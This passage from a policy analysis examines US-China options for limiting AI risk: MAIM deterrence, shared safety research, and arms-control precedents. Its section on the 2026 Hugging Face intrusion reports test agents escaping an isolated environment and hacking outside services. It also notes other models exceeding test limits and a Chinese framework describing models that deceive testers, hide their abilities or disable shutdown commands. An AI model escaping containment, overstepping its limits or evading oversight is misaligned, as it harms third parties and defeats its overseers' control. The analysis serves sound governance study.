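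Tighter chip controls would make a slowdown more feasible by increasing E in the formula, but they also support the Chinese view that the slowdown is part of a plan to contain China. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that Beijing will never accept an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place. He would use the threat of restricting trade to get a deal that binds both sides, which implies that Washington should be ready to ease the restrictions once China agrees. Amodei would keep the export controls in place while the two countries talk, which protects the US lead better but gives China less reason to sign.

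How much the United States wants an agreement depends mostly on how much time it thinks safety needs. If a few months are enough, it can slow down alone for that long. If Amodei's figure of a year or two is right, it needs either an agreement or great success in slowing China by other means. If Lifland is right, only an agreement would be enough.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI) proposed a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, they argue that a state has reason to fear a rival's superintelligence whether or not the rival can control it, because a rival in control could dominate everyone else and a loss of control would endanger everyone. They conclude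 that states will disable such a project rather than wait for it to succeed, and that no state will start one because each knows this.

The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side attacks because the other could still strike back. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, so its weapons must be able to survive one. Under MAIM, a state instead threatens to act first, against a project that has not yet hurt anyone, and the threat depends on that project being unable to survive an attack.

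Unlike export controls, MAIM would also give the country that is behind some leverage, since China could threaten American data centres. For MAIM to work, each side has to see what the other is doing, agree with the other on what is intolerable, and be able to stop it without starting a war.

To threaten sabotage credibly, a state must be able to see its rival's progress. Large data centres are hard to hide, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect ordinary espionage to reveal much of what happens inside them. But satellite images can't show whether a building full of chips is serving customers or automating research, and a better algorithm or an unannounced model may leave no outward sign. If AI speeds up its own development, a dangerous change might also happen faster than an intelligence agency can notice it and persuade its government to act. Attacking a harmless project by mistake would be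 just as serious as missing a dangerous one.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that deterrence needs clear red lines that each side can monitor. Superintelligence itself is a poor red line, because sabotage may come too late once a state is sure its rival has it. Hendrycks and colleagues would separate destabilising projects from acceptable uses of AI, and they regard AI that improves itself without human help as the main warning sign. This sign is hard to apply in 2026, when AI already does much of the research at leading laboratories. If states drew the line at today's level of automation, every leading laboratory would become a target, but waiting for full automation might be too late.

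**Being able to stop it.** Hendrycks and colleagues think sabotage is relatively easy, because the methods range from covert interference to military strikes. But sabotage may only delay a project. Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran soon replaced them. If each act of sabotage set an AI project back by three months and the saboteur needed six months to prepare the next, the project would still advance at half its normal speed. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* therefore treats it as an open question whether states could repeat sabotage often enough, and whether they would develop the means in time.

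Even a high chance of sabotage may not deter a state that expects a very large gain. In an invented example, a project costs 10 and success is worth 100. If sabotage only wastes the money, the project is worth trying unless the chance of sabotage is above 90 per cent. If sabotage also leads to a conflict that does 100 worth of damage to the builder, a chance above 45 per cent is enough to make the project not worth trying. The risk of escalation makes the threat more effective, but also makes sabotage much more dangerous to carry out.

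Hendrycks and colleagues want the rivals to make clear in advance how each would respond, from spying to open attack, so that neither mistakes a limited act for the start of a war. They also suggest building data centres far from cities, as nuclear powers did with missile silos. This would save lives in a strike, but it might also make one easier for a government to order. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a crash American programme to build superintelligence would typically lead to "extreme escalation", which they see as a reason not to start one. But the threat deters leaders only if they believe a nuclear-armed rival would attack private companies on foreign soil, and nobody has tested whether it would.

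Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see MAIM as a promising alternative to racing, because both sides slow down when each can stop the other. They also warn that if AI companies became good at keeping out spies and saboteurs, only the threat of missile attacks would remain, which would be very unstable. This may be MAIM's most serious weakness. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* describes the narrow range of security in which deterrence could work, strong enough to keep models away from criminals and terrorists but weak enough for rival states to watch and interfere.

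MAIM therefore conflicts with a slowdown by the leader alone. Parrack wants American laboratories to use the extra time to shut out foreign spies, since a lead is worth nothing if rivals can steal it. If the laboratories succeeded, China could no longer see how far American AI had progressed, and it would lose its less violent ways of stopping that progress. It might then suspect that an American slowdown was a pretense.

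Hendrycks and colleagues reply to doubts of this kind partly by saying that they are describing the situation rather than recommending it. In their view, a great power will try to stop a rival from building something that could end its independence, with or without agreed rules. If so, the United States and China need to make that stand-off less dangerous, and an agreement is one way to do it. It could define in advance which projects would be intolerable and let inspectors gather some of the information that spies would otherwise collect, so that companies could improve their security without alarming the other side. Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest inspections, with AI helping to protect commercial secrets.

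A government's willingness to sign an agreement not to build superintelligence depends on what it thinks would happen without one. If it expects its rival to detect and stop any attempt, it gives up little by signing. But a government that thinks it could hide or defend such a project would be giving up a real chance of winning, and would have a reason to sign only if it also feared losing control of what it built.

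## Finding the risks that rivals both want to limit

Loss of control is one of several dangers that the United States and China might agree to limit. Rivals share an interest in limiting a danger if it would harm both, neither can prevent it alone, and cooperating would not give one an advantage over the other. For example, the two governments have agreed to work together against money laundering through cryptocurrency, as Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues note in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025). Criminals can move the money through either country, and neither government becomes weaker by helping to stop them.

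### Which dangers pass the test

| Danger or dispute | Does it harm both? | Can one side prevent it alone? | Does cooperating cost an advantage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Yes | No | Little for warnings, possibly a lot for limits on training |
| Terrorists or criminals using AI | Yes | No | Little for closed models, more for open-weight ones |
| Cyber incidents that spread | Yes | No | Some, because software flaws are also useful for spying |
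| AI in nuclear command | Yes | No | Very little |
| Accidental military escalation | Yes | No | Little |
| Access to chips | No, one side's gain is the other's loss | Does not apply | Yes |
| Military advantage | No, one side's gain is the other's loss | Does not apply | Yes |
| Political content | No, they disagree about what is harmful | Yes, each sets its own rules at home | Little |

An AI that escaped onto the internet could spread to computers in both the United States and China, and even the most careful American laboratories could not prevent an accident in a Chinese one. Warning each other of an escape would require each side to give up far less than limiting training would.

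Criminals and terrorists can choose whichever model has the weakest safeguards. If, for example, American models refused 95 per cent of requests for help with a computer virus and Chinese models refused 60 per cent, raising the American figure to 99 per cent would hardly help, because attackers would already be using the Chinese models. Open-weight models make an agreement harder, since users can remove their safeguards. The only sure way to keep a dangerous model from criminals is not to publish its weights, which would hurt Chinese developers more than American ones.

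Companies in both countries use much of the same software, so an attack that starts in one can spread to the other. Both governments would want an early warning, but neither wants to reveal which software flaws it knows about or which of its systems are most exposed. Bucknall and colleagues point out that even joint research on how AI might attack infrastructure could require such disclosures. The two sides are therefore more likely to share warnings and fixes than to share everything they know.

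Nuclear command is the easiest area for agreement. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans would keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. A computer error could destroy both countries, and the agreement did not require either to give up any weapons.

Preventing accidental escalation takes more preparation. If an AI agent broke into a power grid by mistake, the victim might take it for the start of a war. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that agreed contacts and procedures would help each side find out early in a crisis what had happened and what the other intended. Such arrangements can fail in a crisis. In 1999, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

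The United States and China can still bargain over chips, even though they do not share an interest in limiting them. Each would be trading concessions with the other, and the deal would last only as long as both thought the exchange was fair.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 Hugging Face announced that an AI system had attacked it without human direction, but did not identify the source. About a week later OpenAI disclosed that the system was its own, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *OpenAI autonomous AI agent escaped security test and hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

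OpenAI was testing some of its most advanced models in what it described as a highly isolated environment. The agents, about 700 according to Lim and Kok, broke out, reached the internet and hacked into Hugging Face while pursuing the goal of the test. Moon reported in *OpenAI says the rogue agent that hacked Hugging Face also breached other services* (2026) that OpenAI later found breaches of other services.

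When Hugging Face investigated an accident that American models had caused, tight restrictions made American models less useful. It used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from China's Z.ai, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). An agreement that simply required models to refuse more questions about hacking could make such investigations harder.

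Other laboratories had similar accidents. Anthropic found that its models had compromised three organisations in July, and Google's Gemini also went beyond the limits of its safety tests, according to the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026). In August Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a British test environment.

These cases made loss of control harder to dismiss as a distant possibility. A Chinese state-affiliated think tank had earlier ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term, according to *AI Safety in China #24*, by the Beijing-based AI safety organisation Concordia AI. But OpenAI's agents were pursuing a goal that people had set, and nothing suggests that they sought power for themselves. The intrusion is therefore better evidence that laboratories cannot reliably contain their models than that AI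 will try to take over.

The intrusion also shows how an international crisis could start. For about a week, the public knew that an AI had attacked a company but not whose AI it was. If the target had been a Chinese bank, Beijing might have spent that week wondering whether the US government was responsible.

### Common ground among scientists and in official documents

Chinese and Western scientists have been discussing these dangers unofficially since 2023, in what diplomats call Track II meetings. The best known are the International Dialogues on AI Safety. In 2023 the participants asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, according to *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024). The following year in Beijing they proposed red lines for AI, including copying itself without human involvement and deceiving regulators.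 Their statements are not binding, but scientists can propose limits that officials are not yet ready to support.

Official positions overlap less evenly. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 30 Chinese and 14 American documents from governments, companies and other bodies. It found strong agreement that AI should be reliable and that users should have information about how it works. Both sides also wanted to use AI to make other AI safer. Agreement was only moderate on dangerous capabilities and cyber security, and weak on privacy.

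Even when both countries worry about the same danger, they may classify it differently. A Chinese state think tank tested models for knowledge of hazardous chemicals, but classed this under "content security", with gambling and pornography. In the American documents, the question was how much AI would help someone build a weapon. The Chinese documents included some concern about AI that copies itself or evades control, but the American ones covered it much more.

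Siddiqui and colleagues collected their documents in April 2024, and the American and Chinese positions have both changed since. Much of their American evidence comes from Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, which the US government later rescinded. China, meanwhile, has published much more about loss of control. The two countries may therefore agree more about the danger than the study found, but less about how governments should respond.

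The study recommends that the governments discuss how to test models for abilities that threaten national security and how to keep such models from terrorists and criminals. Technical bodies could work on making ordinary commercial products more reliable and harder to attack, and companies could agree on ways to label AI-generated content. Agreement on these commercial topics would be easier but would do little to prevent a catastrophe.

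### Which safety research rivals could share

Some safety research also makes AI more capable. Developers often train models by having people rate their answers, which makes the models less likely to give harmful answers but also more useful. Bucknall and colleagues therefore ask whether joint work in a given field could advance dangerous abilities, help the rival more than one's own side, reveal secrets, or give a partner the chance to do harm.

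| Field | Example | Main danger of working together |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Showing how much compute a developer used for training | Work on chips could reveal their weaknesses, and a partner could build in a hidden way to cheat |
| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | Countries may push for standards that favour their own companies |
| Infrastructure | A shared computing centre for safety research | A partner could use it to build stronger AI or plant a back door |
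| Evaluation | Testing a model's ability to carry out cyber attacks | Methods that bring out a model's full ability can also improve it, and the tests may reveal secrets |

They conclude that verification and protocols are easier to share than infrastructure and evaluation. Rivals can write protocols from what both already know, and they can publish verification software so that outsiders can look for hidden flaws. Some work on infrastructure and evaluation is also fairly safe to share, such as testing the systems that monitor AI rather than the AI itself.

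For similar reasons, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs in the early 1960s for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear explosions. Americans were safer if Soviet weapons had these devices too, and the early ones were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets.

The most valuable safety tests are also among the most sensitive. A laboratory that shares its best method for testing whether a model can help make a biological weapon may also show others how to get that help. But governments can agree that every developer should test for this ability, and agree on what result should stop a release, without exchanging test questions.

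Academic cooperation could build on existing ties. Since 2017, American AI safety researchers have written more papers with colleagues in China than with colleagues in any other foreign country, although most of their papers have no foreign co-author.

### What China says about the danger

The clearest official account of China's concerns is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which the national standards committee TC260 writes under the guidance of the country's internet regulator. In the 2024 version, the committee did not rule out AI one day acquiring resources, copying itself and competing with humans for control. In 2025 it added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence.

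TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) is less speculative. It covers models that deceive testers, hide their abilities or disable the commands meant to shut them down. It also describes models that broke out of a test and hacked real systems to improve their scores, which closely matches the Hugging Face case. TC260 warns that AI has begun to speed up its own improvement and that people may not be able to predict or control where this leads.

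The framework does not bind companies, though the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a US think tank, wrote that the previous version might show which standards and regulations would come next. Innovation is still TC260's first priority. The committee also counts foreign export controls as a safety risk, because they can cut off supplies of chips and software. Chinese officials could therefore use talks on "AI safety" to raise the dispute over chips, which fails the test for a shared interest.

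China's leaders have made similar statements. In July Xi said that AI should "always remain under human control". In September the state security minister, Chen Yixin, warned that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could threaten China's critical infrastructure. Beijing therefore fears both AI that escapes human control and American AI that works as intended.

China's international proposals focus more on development. Its Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 included detailed safety proposals, but it was unclear how anyone would carry them out, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on that year's World AI Conference in Shanghai. China also proposed a world AI cooperation body. A year later, 29 countries signed its founding agreement, including Russia, Brazil and Indonesia but no major Western democracy, according to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo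 and colleagues, 2026). The body mainly offers developing countries training and access to computing and data, and without the United States it cannot settle limits between the two leading powers.

Chinese experts disagree about how much they can expect from Washington. Sun said in China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026) that the two countries compete over chips and models but share the risks of cyber attacks, biological threats and loss of control over agents. Alvin Graylin's contacts in Shanghai were willing to cooperate but doubted that the United States would honour an agreement. Several argued that if Americans cared about safety, they would let Chinese laboratories have more compute, because developers who are short of it do less testing. That argument suits companies that want more chips, and they could just as easily use the extra chips to train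 stronger models.

### What laboratories do about it

Graylin found that Chinese laboratories mostly treat safety as obeying government rules, which are mainly about information and political content, and that loss of control was largely absent from their priorities. He therefore expects proposals about cyber, biological and chemical attacks to get further with Beijing than proposals about AI escaping human control. Paul Triolo, who attended the same conference, was more hopeful and called Xi's remarks on safety groundbreaking. TC260's latest framework, published two months later, supports Triolo's view of the government but provides little evidence about the companies.

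Concordia AI's tests suggest why that difference matters. In May 2026, headlines in its *AI Safety in China* reported that leading models had become better protected against misuse, but that safety against loss of control had stagnated. By August, its measures of risk had risen several-fold. In response, ByteDance has since set up a safety department, and Moonshot has limited the use of Kimi for cyber attacks.

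China also lacks a single institute with the authority to test every frontier model. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes as the country's self-declared counterpart to foreign safety institutes, is a network of organisations. Triolo thinks the Shanghai AI Laboratory may be the most technically capable tester among Chinese institutions. But it builds its own models, and there is little public evidence that it can demand access to companies' models before release.

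American laboratories publish fuller safety plans, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that these sometimes lacked numerical limits, independent audits or a clear decision-maker. The law requires Chinese companies to label AI-generated content and report incidents, so the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) judged them more accountable than Western companies on some measures.

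### What the United States wants

The Biden and Trump administrations have talked about AI danger differently. Biden's 2023 executive order asked agencies to examine how AI might help people make weapons or attack computer networks, and it required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. In 2025 Vice-President JD Vance said that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety".

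The Trump administration is still worried about who gets powerful AI. In May 2026 Bessent told CNBC that the United States and China would discuss how to keep frontier models from terrorists, criminals and other non-state actors, according to the website ClawdBytes (2026). He said the talks were possible "because we are in the lead". Trump rejects a slowdown and has written that his own leadership and regulatory powers are enough protection. But his administration reviews frontier models before release, under a system the German Marshall Fund considers voluntary only in name.

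The United States has a clear interest in stopping misuse by others but has been less willing to limit its own laboratories. China fears both American models and losing control of AI, but does not want rules that keep it behind. Both can accept warnings about incidents and measures against terrorists without giving up much. A joint limit on training would require the United States to risk its lead and China to accept catching up more slowly.

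### The case against talking

Some critics doubt that China means the same thing by safety as Western governments do. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that the Communist Party's political goals constrain Chinese companies and scientists, and that parts of its approach are unsafe by the standards of freer societies. Their concern is a good reason to keep political content out of a common standard, but a weaker reason to refuse talks on biological weapons, because the Party could want to prevent an epidemic even if it does not value free speech.

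China could also use talks to gain time, catching up if American laboratories slowed down while diplomats negotiated. But talks do not require anyone to wait. In November, two months after the governments announced their dialogue, the United States tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies. The risk would be real if Washington held back such measures to keep the talks going.

Graylin describes a related objection, that Beijing asks for things that matter to Washington and offers little in return. Chinese contacts most often asked him for companies to be removed from American sanctions and export-control lists. He agrees with the sceptics about China's motives but thinks an arrangement is still worthwhile if it improves on the present and gives both sides something they can check. He would try conditionally removing a few companies from the lists, along with creating tests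 that both countries recognise and a shared vocabulary for incidents. Washington could start with the tests and vocabulary, which would concede much less than lifting restrictions.

Officials can also use talks to gather intelligence, and some former US officials consider that an advantage. Jeannette Chu, who oversaw export controls at the US embassy in Beijing, said that dialogue shows Americans where Chinese AI is going and where it has succeeded and failed (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). She added that it helps the United States understand Chinese vulnerabilities and "how to exploit" them. Her argument answers Americans who think talks benefit only China, but it could persuade Beijing to reveal less.

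Governments can reduce that problem by choosing topics that require them to reveal little. For example, a warning about an escaped agent could include what it attacked and how to stop it, without explaining how the developer trained it. Such a warning would also be a fair test of sincerity, because a government that only wanted to look cooperative would be reluctant to report an embarrassing accident at one of its own companies, even if it would gladly sign a statement about human control.

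## Choosing which arms-control precedents to reason from

Rivals that want to limit the same danger still need a form of agreement that both can accept, and most proposals for AI borrow one from arms control. Arms control has had few successes. The world spent about 2.2 per cent of its output on armed forces in 2016, and most of that spending was not subject to agreed limits. Two theories from political science help explain why agreements are rare and why a few have worked.

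### How much inspection a deal can bear

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that rivals fail to agree on limiting their weapons because inspections that catch cheating also reveal other military information. They find the usual explanation, fear of cheating, incomplete because inspectors with enough access could catch any cheating. But someone who searches a base for banned missiles also sees how well the base is defended. A deal therefore needs enough inspection to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would rather use what it has learned to attack or build more weapons than keep the deal.

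If later years count as much as the present one, their condition for a state to keep its word is

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret weapons programme succeeds in a given year, and τ is the chance that the rival detects one that has not yet succeeded. S is the largest reward the rival can offer for compliance, G is what the state gains if the programme succeeds, and k is what the programme costs. Suppose that S is 30, G is 100 and k is 2. A deal then requires a detection rate of 50 per cent if the programme has a 20 per cent chance of success, and about 90 per cent if it has a 30 per cent chance. Suppose also that any inspection good enough to catch more than 70 per cent of cheating would reveal too many secrets. The two states can then make a deal over the slower weapon but not the faster one.

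Coe and Vaynman found this conflict in Iraq, in Europe between the world wars and in the Cold War. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Saddam Hussein lived in some of the palaces they wanted to search, and the United States was trying to have him overthrown. In the 1920s and 1930s Britain refused inspections of its forces, which would have shown France how poorly prepared they were. Yet the great powers did agree to limit battleships, in 1922 and 1930. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies could check compliance.

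### Which technologies are hardest to limit

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) gives two reasons why the conflict between inspection and secrecy is worse for some technologies than for others. The first is that military and civilian versions look alike, so inspectors have to look more closely. The second is that armed forces and companies use the technology for many purposes, so a close look reveals more secrets.

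| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military and civilian versions look different | Long-range missiles since about 1970: few obstacles to a deal | Warships and aircraft: deals that rely on spying or restricted inspections |
| Military and civilian versions look alike | Plants that make nuclear material: deals with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, modern biotechnology, satellites since about 1970: almost no deals |

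Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right-hand corner the "dead zone". Of the 24 technologies they examined, five fell into it, and of those only biotechnology produced an agreement. Satellites show how a technology can end up there. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. When the superpowers discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons in 1978, Soviet negotiators wanted it to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans replied that the Shuttle was not a weapon, but could not find a way to prove it without exposing other secrets. Those talks failed, as did two later rounds.

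Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the dead zone and call the obstacles to controlling it "insurmountable". That conclusion goes further than their evidence. Their data leave out technologies that only improve other weapons, which is much of what AI does in an army. They also judge AI as a whole, whereas in the nuclear case they looked only at the production of bomb material, the part that inspectors can watch. Limiting the few hundred largest computing sites would be a narrower task than limiting AI as a whole. As an alternative, Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating what states do with a technology rather than what they possess, but then a state can respond to a violation only after the damage is done.

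### The plan to hand over the atom

In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed that an international authority control the world's uranium and run every dangerous nuclear plant. Under the Baruch Plan, named after the American delegate who presented it to the United Nations, inspectors would have had free access everywhere, and no country could have vetoed the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working, but the Soviet Union wanted them destroyed first. It abstained when a UN commission approved the plan that December. The plan never took effect, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

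Coe and Vaynman's theory fits this failure well. Inspectors who could go anywhere in the Soviet Union would also have found targets for American bombers. According to a 1951 CIA report, the United States faced the same problem, because more thorough inspection would make it harder for the Soviets to hide weapons but would also reveal more American secrets. Vaynman and Volpe's theory fits less well, because nuclear technology is among those they expect states to be able to control with inspections, as states did 22 years after this failure.

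The balance of power changed between the Baruch Plan of 1946 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz 2025), a review of 43 studies, reports Boudreaux and colleagues' argument that Moscow saw the Baruch Plan as a way to make American dominance permanent. By 1968 each superpower could destroy the other, and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb. China would see a freeze on frontier AI while the United States is ahead as Moscow saw the Baruch Plan. Other scholars in the review also blame secrecy and American domestic politics for the plan's failure, and we can't tell from one case which cause mattered most.

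### Limits that a satellite or a sensor could check

In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on long-range missiles, with inspections, and the Soviet Union refused. Eight years later the two countries agreed to limits without inspections. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed each side two sites for shooting down incoming missiles, and an interim agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. Each side counted the other's launchers by satellite and promised not to interfere with the satellites or hide launchers from them.

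Coe and Vaynman attribute the change to better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe point out that the missiles had changed too. In the early 1960s both countries used the same rockets and similar launch pads to send up spacecraft and test missiles. By 1970 the missiles stood in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known sites. Both changes happened in the same years, so we cannot tell from this case which mattered more. The answer is important for AI because better satellites cannot make two uses of the same data centre look different.

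The interim agreement expired in 1977, though both sides observed it for years afterwards, and the United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002. The interim agreement had limited launchers but not warheads, so both countries fitted several warheads to each missile. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) argues that the Nixon administration signed the agreements to pursue disarmament, stability and its own advantage at the same time.

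The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Satellites could not reliably count these missiles because they were small and travelled on mobile launchers. The United States had first demanded inspections at any time and in any place. The Soviets refused, and the Americans realised they did not want Soviet inspectors in their own factories on those terms either.

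A narrower form of inspection made the INF Treaty possible. Inspectors kept permanent watch at one missile plant in each country. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes how their equipment distinguished banned missiles from permitted ones by measuring the neutrons they gave off. The measurements revealed nothing about the design of the permitted missiles. Soviet leaders had meanwhile concluded that their generals' secrecy mostly hid waste and incompetence.

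The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty by 1991, and inspections ended ten years later, as the treaty provided. Vaynman and Volpe see that end date as a sensible way to limit what inspectors could learn. But without inspections, the United States had only its own intelligence as evidence when it accused Russia of building a banned cruise missile. Russia denied the charge, and the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019.

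### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It allows work on dangerous microbes for medicine and defence, and it has no inspectors. A country that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may hold a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its biological weapons programme. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, and much of the work took place at Biopreparat, officially a civilian organisation for vaccines and medicines. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people nearby, and Moscow blamed the deaths on bad meat. Western governments learned the size of the programme only when a senior scientist defected in 1989, and Russia's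 president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted to it in 1992.

The convention is still in force, and most countries probably comply with it. But both theories would have predicted its problems. Vaccine plants and weapons plants use much the same equipment, and inspections thorough enough to tell them apart could expose drug companies' secrets and a country's defences against disease. The United States gave those reasons when it rejected an inspection system in 2001. The Soviet case is the clearest warning against an AI treaty that bans a kind of research and relies on governments to report on themselves.

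### Rules for behaviour in a crisis

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took about twelve hours to reach Washington in full. The following June the two governments agreed to set up a direct teleprinter link between their capitals. Operators tested it every hour, and it needed no other checking. In June 1967, when Israeli forces attacked an American ship, President Lyndon Johnson used the link to tell Moscow that the American aircraft heading for the area were going to help the ship. The governments have since modernised the link several times, and it outlasted the Soviet Union.

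American and Soviet warships had also been colliding, or nearly colliding, as they shadowed each other. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972 required captains to keep their distance, signal their manoeuvres and stop aiming guns at each other's ships in mock attacks. Neither navy had to give up ships or let inspectors on board. Crews could see when the other side broke a rule, and officers from both navies met every year to review complaints. Dangerous encounters became less common but did not end. In 1988 two Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American ones in the Black Sea. The agreement stayed in force, and Russia later took it over.

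These two agreements did not limit weapons, so they avoided the conflict between checking and secrecy but also did nothing to slow the arms race. They are good models for AI incidents, except that the party responsible can be harder to identify than a ship at sea. Hugging Face did not know for about a week whose AI had attacked it. Rules for the behaviour of AI agents will therefore be much weaker unless governments can quickly find out where an agent came from.

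### How AI differs from nuclear weapons

| | Nuclear weapons | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce inputs | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Advanced chips, though anyone can copy a finished model |
| Visibility | Large plants, and material that gives off radiation | Large data centres, but no outward sign of what the chips are doing |
| Private ownership | Governments built the weapons and closely license civilian plants | Companies build the models and own most of the chips |
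| Civilian value | Mainly electricity | Uses in almost every industry |
| Speed of change | A bomb needs roughly as much material as it did decades ago | The compute needed for a given ability falls every year |
| Who an accident harms | Mostly people near the site, though fallout can cross borders | Possibly people in any connected country, within hours |

Some of these differences are smaller than they look. An American official wrote in 1967 that spies could often find a nuclear plant but that "what goes on in those facilities is usually impossible to determine without inspection". The same is true of data centres. Private ownership may even help, since Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to expose fewer military secrets when civilian firms run the sites and a free press already reports on them. This describes American data centres better than Chinese ones. Chemical companies pressed for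 limits on inspections under the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention to protect their trade secrets, but governments still agreed on a treaty that included inspections.

AI's civilian uses pose a harder problem for inspection. An inspector at a nuclear power station learns little about the country's tanks or aircraft, which helps explain why so many states let inspectors in. In 1967, West Germany feared that Soviet inspectors would steal its nuclear technology, but did not worry about its other secrets. A large data centre may serve banks, hospitals and the army at once, so inspecting it could expose secrets from all of them.

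The speed of change may be the most serious difference. If the compute needed for a given result falls by two-thirds each year, then after two years a ceiling of 10²⁶ operations will allow a model that would once have needed nine times as many. Negotiators would have to keep lowering the ceiling to keep its effect constant.

Even a complete pause would become harder to keep over time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower that is six months behind and would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped, partly because it has less to copy as it gets closer. But both sides keep installing chips during the pause, so after two years the follower could secretly catch up in less than six months, and the leader would have to monitor it much more closely. On Gan's figures, monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth after about 19 months. If monitoring cost half as much,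 the agreement could last almost 32 months. The figures are illustrative and depend on compute doubling every six months, but the overall trend is convincing. Nuclear treaties faced this problem to a much smaller degree.

Withdrawal clauses raise a similar difficulty. The United States gave six months' notice before it left the ABM Treaty, and most estimates from 2026 put the American lead in AI at four to eight months. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends four months' notice, about as long as the fastest construction of a large data centre has taken so far. He also found that none of the arms-control and environmental treaties he surveyed specified when its limits would no longer be needed. He proposes setting a fixed period at the start and having a new organisation work out the conditions for relaxing the limits after that period.

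AI may be easier to reach agreement on than earlier weapons in only one respect, the risk of accidents. The anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk killed Soviet citizens, and Moscow was able to hide the cause for years. An escaped AI can cross borders, so each government has a direct interest in how careful the other is. But no event has convinced all sides of AI's dangers. Several studies in Hatz's review contrast this disagreement with Hiroshima, which left no one in doubt about the dangers of the bomb.

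### An atomic agency or a non-proliferation treaty for AI

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, promotes civilian nuclear technology and checks that nobody diverts it to weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted the agency's inspections. In return they gained access to civilian nuclear technology, while the five countries that already had the bomb kept their weapons.

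AI companies have often proposed something similar. In May 2026, an OpenAI executive supported a US-led global body with China as a member, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026). In July, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, named the IAEA as one model for a US-led forum that would set standards and share the technology with those who follow its rules, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. Chesterman and Hall (2026), in *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, want a global agency so that neither a few companies nor a few powerful states decide the future of AI. Beijing would probably find such an agency easier to accept than a forum led by Washington.

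Belfield (2024) gives the most detailed version in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. An International AI Agency would set safety standards, monitor large training runs and share the benefits of AI. A Secure Chips Agreement would give the agency some power by letting only countries that met its standards import advanced chips. The agreement would start with a register listing each advanced chip under its own number, followed by random audits.

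Critics think the comparison between AI and nuclear technology is misleading. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that AI is a general-purpose technology and differs too fundamentally from nuclear technology for the comparison to serve as a basis for policy. Stewart (2023), in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, doubts that a system designed to account for nuclear material would suit AI. Other critics in Hatz's review add that software is hard to track, that it changes faster than institutions do, and that the IAEA has had trouble enforcing its own rules.

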